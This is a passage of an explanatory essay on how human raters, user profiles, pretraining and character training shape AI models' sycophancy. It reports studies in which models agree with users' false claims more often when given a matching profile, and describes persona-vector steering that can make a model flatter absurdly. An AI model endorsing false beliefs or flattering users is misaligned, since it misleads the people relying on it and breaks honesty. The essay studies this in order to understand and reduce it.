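Some of the changes may not be deference. A model that has learned a group's views on family duty may judge a family quarrel differently and side with the post's author because the author is right by those views. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this for the measures based on Reddit posts. They also trained each version only once and did not train models on randomly formed groups, which would have shown how much models differ without any demographic pattern. Their training data contained opinions on survey questions, not ratings of how an assistant responded to a user's mistake, so it probably encouraged deference less than a group's real preference data would.

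### What a user's profile does

An assistant can also adapt to a user without further training if it receives a profile or past conversations along with the question. Meta's researchers tested this in the last part of *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages to elicit unwarranted agreement, each in the voice of one of 953 invented people. Fourteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta each answered the same messages with and without various kinds of background information.

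| Background before the message | Change in unwarranted agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation in the user's voice | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
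| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |

The mismatched profile is the most informative control because it contained the same kind of text as the matching one. A profile seems to increase agreement mainly when it fits the person making the claim. Personal conversation had some effect even when it came from a different invented person, which suggests that a sociable context also encourages agreement.

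Every model agreed more when it was given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was no smaller for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) than for medium-stakes ones (6.94). Putting a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect.

These figures don't predict how often deployed assistants will wrongly agree, because the researchers invented the users and designed the messages to provoke agreement. The experiment also changed only the background information and did not test personalised reward models. But it shows that unwarranted agreement can increase without new ratings, simply because the assistant knows more about the user.

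### Values and mistakes

A user's values can change which answer is best for them but not whether a factual claim is true, so respecting those values doesn't require endorsing the user's mistakes. A grieving religious user may want advice that draws on faith, and such advice may well be better for them. If the same user thinks unused muscle turns into fat, that belief is as wrong as it would be for anyone else.

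A choice between two answers doesn't record this distinction. The table shows how each method would treat a false belief held by 30% of raters, who always choose the answer that agrees with it while everyone else chooses the correction.

| Method | Treatment of the false belief |
|---|---|
| Distributional reward model | Predicts a wide range of scores, just as it would for a difference in taste |
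| Several reward models that vote | Gives 30% of the voting weight to models that favour agreement |
| Jury | Depends on who has a seat; informed jurors help if the data identifies them |
| MaxMin-RLHF | May treat the believers as a group to satisfy |
| Personalised reward model | Learns to agree with the believers |
| CoVal | Could show the reason as a written criterion, which a reviewer can reject |

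CoVal's written criteria make the distinction visible, but a person or model still has to judge each one. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* judges the user's claim directly. It labels claims based on faith or values separately, so an assistant can respect a religious belief without being marked as sycophantic. On 99 examples that the researchers kept out of its instructions, the grader matched experts' verdicts on unwarranted agreement 92.9% of the time.

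A developer could combine such a grader with a personalised reward model:

score for user u = fit with u's tastes and values − λ × (1 if the answer endorses a false claim, otherwise 0).

Because the first term differs between users but the penalty λ is the same for everyone, λ must be large enough to outweigh the preferences of the people who hold the belief. Someone who chooses the agreeing answer 65% of the time gives that answer a lead of 0.62, so λ would have to be about three times the 0.20 that cancels the pool's preference in the muscle example. None of the studies described here trained an assistant this way.

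The hardest cases mix values with facts. The manager's remark about women expresses a prejudice, but it is also a claim about their ability to lead. The user who thinks her cover letter is ready may want a gentle reply, and an assistant can learn that from her past choices, but her preference doesn't change the fact that the letter doesn't mention the job.

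## Whose judgment the data stands for

A developer who keeps every rater's judgment still has to decide what those judgments are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles raters may have. They may extend the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time to read. They may supply evidence about facts or about what some community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that the developer has a reason to act on their choice because of who they are, even if it thinks they chose badly.

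### One business plan, three roles

Suppose a user wants to open a café and asks the assistant to tell her what is great about her business plan. The plan needs 400 customers a day in a village of 900 people. Answer A praises the menu and says the plan is ready to show a bank. Answer B praises the menu, then points out that the village is probably too small to supply that many customers. Of 100 raters, 60 choose A. The table applies Coyne's account to this case, with the evidence role split in two.

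| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What to do with the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who can predict what the developer would choose | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare it with the developer's own verdict, and overrule raters who differ |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know small businesses, such as lenders | Given what you know, which answer is right about the plan? | Try to find the right answer, since the 60 may be wrong |
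| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample of the community | Which answer would most people here want? | Record 60%, because the split is the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the assistant be able to leave out the problem? | Apply a fair rule, such as majority vote, and accept the result |

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, shows how the first role would work. It tells the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" when users want a critique. That guidance favours B, but this user asked for praise, and users can override the rule against sycophancy with an explicit instruction. A rater has to guess whether OpenAI would count her request as one. If 60 raters guessed yes and OpenAI's staff disagreed, the company could overrule all 60, because the raters' job was to predict OpenAI's verdict.

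When raters supply evidence about a fact, a bigger pool helps only if each rater is right more often than wrong. If 101 raters each have an independent 60% chance of picking the better answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each rater's chance is 40%, that falls to about 2%. Accuracy this low is a realistic possibility, since hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment did worse than chance in one condition. Three lenders could be more useful here than a thousand raters who don't notice the size of the village.

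If the majority of raters has authority, the developer takes on the greatest obligation, because it must agree in advance to be bound by their decision. The 40 raters who are outvoted must accept it too. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule if they can expect to win on other issues, but raters who always prefer candour might lose on business plans, cover letters and everything else.

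Coyne recommends dividing the task and choosing a role for each part. He gives the developer the final say on tone, because no tone is objectively correct and the product belongs to the developer. Experts should judge facts, the community should supply evidence about what is offensive, and a representative group should have authority over political controversies. In the café example, the developer would decide how warm B should sound, and lenders would judge whether the problem is fatal.

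The division is useful, but tone and accuracy are hard to separate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to sound warm, with warmth defined to include validation, made more factual errors. A developer that uses its right to choose a tone may therefore also change how accurate the answers are. Coyne leaves open who should decide when the separate judgments conflict.

Developers have often mixed the roles without saying so. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they screened raters for agreement with the researchers. They told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't specify whose understanding of those words to use. Some raters may have tried to predict OpenAI's verdict while others gave their own. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

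He also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer selects raters who agree with it and then presents the result as the public's choice. If the assistant flattered people, the raters would seem partly to blame, even though they never had an independent say.

### Representative pools, specialists and written rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not be the only people who decide how a model behaves. It draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks the aim should be to find principles that people widely regard as fair, instead of trying to program in the true moral theory. On this view, people may accept a result they dislike if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

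Another argument for a broader pool is that its members notice more harms, because people often see dangers in their own situation that outsiders miss. Coyne points out that this calls for diversity, which isn't the same as proportional representation. A group that makes up 1% of the population would get one place in a representative pool of 100, and one person can't describe everything that might harm the group.

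Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that anyone who promises better results from public involvement has to show that it can produce them in practice and that rule by experts can't. Experts might get the same results another way, since a developer could, for example, interview people about harms without giving them a vote. The reply doesn't refute the separate argument that people are entitled to a say whether or not it improves the assistant.

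*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises a different objection, that developers should establish whether ratings express real preferences before asking how to combine them. If raters have no opinion about two replies to "Hello", their ratings don't reflect anyone's values, even if the sample of raters is perfectly representative.

The case for using specialists as raters is strongest when there is a fact to get right, such as the dose of a medicine. But a lender who knows a café will fail has no special insight into whether to tell its owner when she has asked only for praise.

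OpenAI argues for written rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, the company says, it would make all the difficult trade-offs itself, and people would have nothing specific to debate. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't determine which values should take priority. Publishing the rules also helps outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy.

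OpenAI wants its assistant to be polite but not to tell white lies. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The assistant may comfort him but may not say it is sure she will. Because this rule is written down, anyone who thinks it too harsh can object to it. Raters making thousands of choices between two answers might teach a model to tell white lies without anyone having written that down.

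But models don't always follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1, the best of OpenAI's models, averaged 79%. Both models are now old, and OpenAI reports its later models comply better. The company still says its models don't fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

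Many developers have not published rules this detailed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* listed no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

A specification also has authors. Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the company's specification, and staff from several departments approve them. Raters who apply it are applying the company's judgment, even if the text is public.

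### Does a matched rater represent anyone?

Suppose a pool includes a 45-year-old woman from Ohio to match census figures. Other women her age in Ohio did not choose her, can't question her and will never learn how she rated anything. Coyne likens a pool that has authority to a "mini-legislature" and acknowledges that its only claim to that authority is that it is random and representative. Nobody voted for the pool, and only the developer consented to it.

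Some political philosophers defend choosing legislators by lot, and Coyne thinks their arguments lend some support to choosing raters at random. Giving one stranger power over everyone else seems hard to justify, but giving it to a large random group seems less so. The comparison is limited because legislators know they are making rules, while a rater usually sees two answers and a request to pick one. The developer can also dismiss the rater.

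Matching also relies on traits that are poor guides to an individual's judgments. Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender, race and education barely helped to predict the judgments of raters whom their model had not seen before. The woman from Ohio may love flattery even if most women who share her traits hate it. With enough raters, such differences can average out, so a matched pool can still be good evidence of what a population prefers. But it would have a better claim to authority if its members knew what they were deciding and the developer had promised to accept the result.

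### Asking the public about the rules

Huang and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, made an early attempt to let the public write a model's principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website for group discussion, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

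The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees.

A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. If everyone in one group supports a statement but only 70% of the other group does, it scores 0.70, even though overall support is almost the same when the groups are equal in size. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would pass. The formula stops one group from imposing a rule on the other, but it also removes any rule that one group cares about greatly and the other rejects.

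The public had no control over several other decisions. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, deleted proposals they considered irrelevant or hateful, and merged similar ones. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They also reworded each statement as an instruction to "choose the response that" best fits it. They describe these choices openly and tried to change the participants' wording as little as possible.

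About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, but the change did not measurably shift which American political groups the model's opinions matched best.

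The experiment offers limited evidence about deference. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model trained on the public's principles explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer. They describe the first model's tone on such questions as less polite and deferential. But they chose these prompts to bring out differences, and they did not measure sycophancy. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings, so the public's principles did not replace the raters' judgments of what is helpful.

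OpenAI took a less direct approach in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who did not read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal behaviour is debatable, and explained the rankings. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, which included expressing uncertainty, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI points out that the model applying the Spec had already learned from human preferences, so some of the agreement could come from learned preferences that matched the participants' rather than from support for the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help separate the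 two.

The sample was also too small to support many conclusions about most countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the other countries averaged around 37 each. A percentage based on 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, products already in development and risks the survey could not reveal. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

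One adopted change mostly clarified an existing rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, gives both versions. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text, which appears in the October 2025 Model Spec, allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the politician, party or topic.

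The same summary lists two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, but the company considered the risk of mass manipulation too great. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced such a feature in October 2025. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reported that by March the company was backing away from it after technical problems and a shift toward business customers.

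Coyne thinks Collective Constitutional AI probably mixes authority with evidence, since a representative group, rather than the developer, chose the principles. OpenAI's survey looks more like evidence alone, because the company kept the final say. OpenAI later reused its survey prompts for CoVal, the dataset of written criteria, which at least lets outsiders examine what participants wanted.

### What the pool doesn't control

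Even a pool of raters with real authority would control only part of an assistant's manner. A reward model usually starts out as a language model and retains what it learned from text before it saw any ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer.

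Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama models' included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. The underlying language models showed the same leanings before any preference training.

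These reward models could also have differed because their makers used different data, so the researchers trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical ratings and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training and had mostly closed with about 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much data, and two existing reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. The method used to train those two is designed to preserve features of the original language model, which may explain why the gap lasted.

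This is strong evidence that the same ratings can produce different reward models, but it concerns values expressed in one-word answers. Christian and colleagues did not measure warmth or agreement with users. They consider preference training effective at changing style and tone, so raters may influence an assistant's manner more than they influence the values studied here.

AI judges also influence how assistants behave. Changing only a judge's rubric changed how often Meta's small models wrongly agreed with users. Coyne notes that when a language model applies written principles, its understanding of the words comes largely from the text it first learned from. Some of the judge's apparent influence may therefore come from pretraining.

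Developers also shape personality on purpose. Lambert calls this character training in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, which describes how Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 in 2024. According to Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, researchers write down traits the model should have. The model then generates user messages relevant to a trait, writes several answers and ranks them by how well they express the trait. Askell described the process as working "without any human data".

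That means no raters choose between the answers, but people still choose the traits, and Anthropic says its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model. The model that ranks the answers may also have learned from human ratings earlier. Lambert describes a small Llama model trained to have different personalities. When asked where to buy steroids, every version refused, but each in a different manner.

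Developers can even change deference without further training. One method records a model's internal activity while it answers under an instruction to flatter, and again under an instruction not to. Subtracting one average from the other gives a list of numbers, v, called a persona vector. While the model writes, the developer changes its activity h at one layer to

h + α × v.

A positive α makes the model more sycophantic, up to absurd flattery, and a negative α makes it less so. Developers can therefore control the trait without consulting raters. This doesn't show how much of an ordinary assistant's sycophancy came from the raters.

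### Why the shares are hard to separate

The same raters can produce different assistants if the base policies differ. In the muscle example, training at β = 5 in Shapira and colleagues' notation raised agreement with the false belief from 30% to 54%. A base policy that started at 10% would reach only 23% with the same raters and the same β.

For a commercial assistant, outsiders don't know the starting rate, the raters' preference or the pressure. These influences also aren't independent, because pretraining affects both the starting point and, through the reward model, how highly agreement scores. Character training may change the starting point or come later. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, its effects are largely unknown outside the companies.

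Some experiments, such as Meta's test of heart reactions and Christian and colleagues' comparison of base models, isolate one influence. Their results can't be placed on a common scale, because the first measured an assistant's manner and the second which words a reward model scored highly.

To compare the influences directly, researchers could train assistants from every combination of two base models and two rater pools, with and without character training. They would then test all eight assistants for sycophancy, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. If the rater pool had a large effect with one base model and a small effect with the other, no single percentage would describe how much of an assistant's deference comes from its raters.
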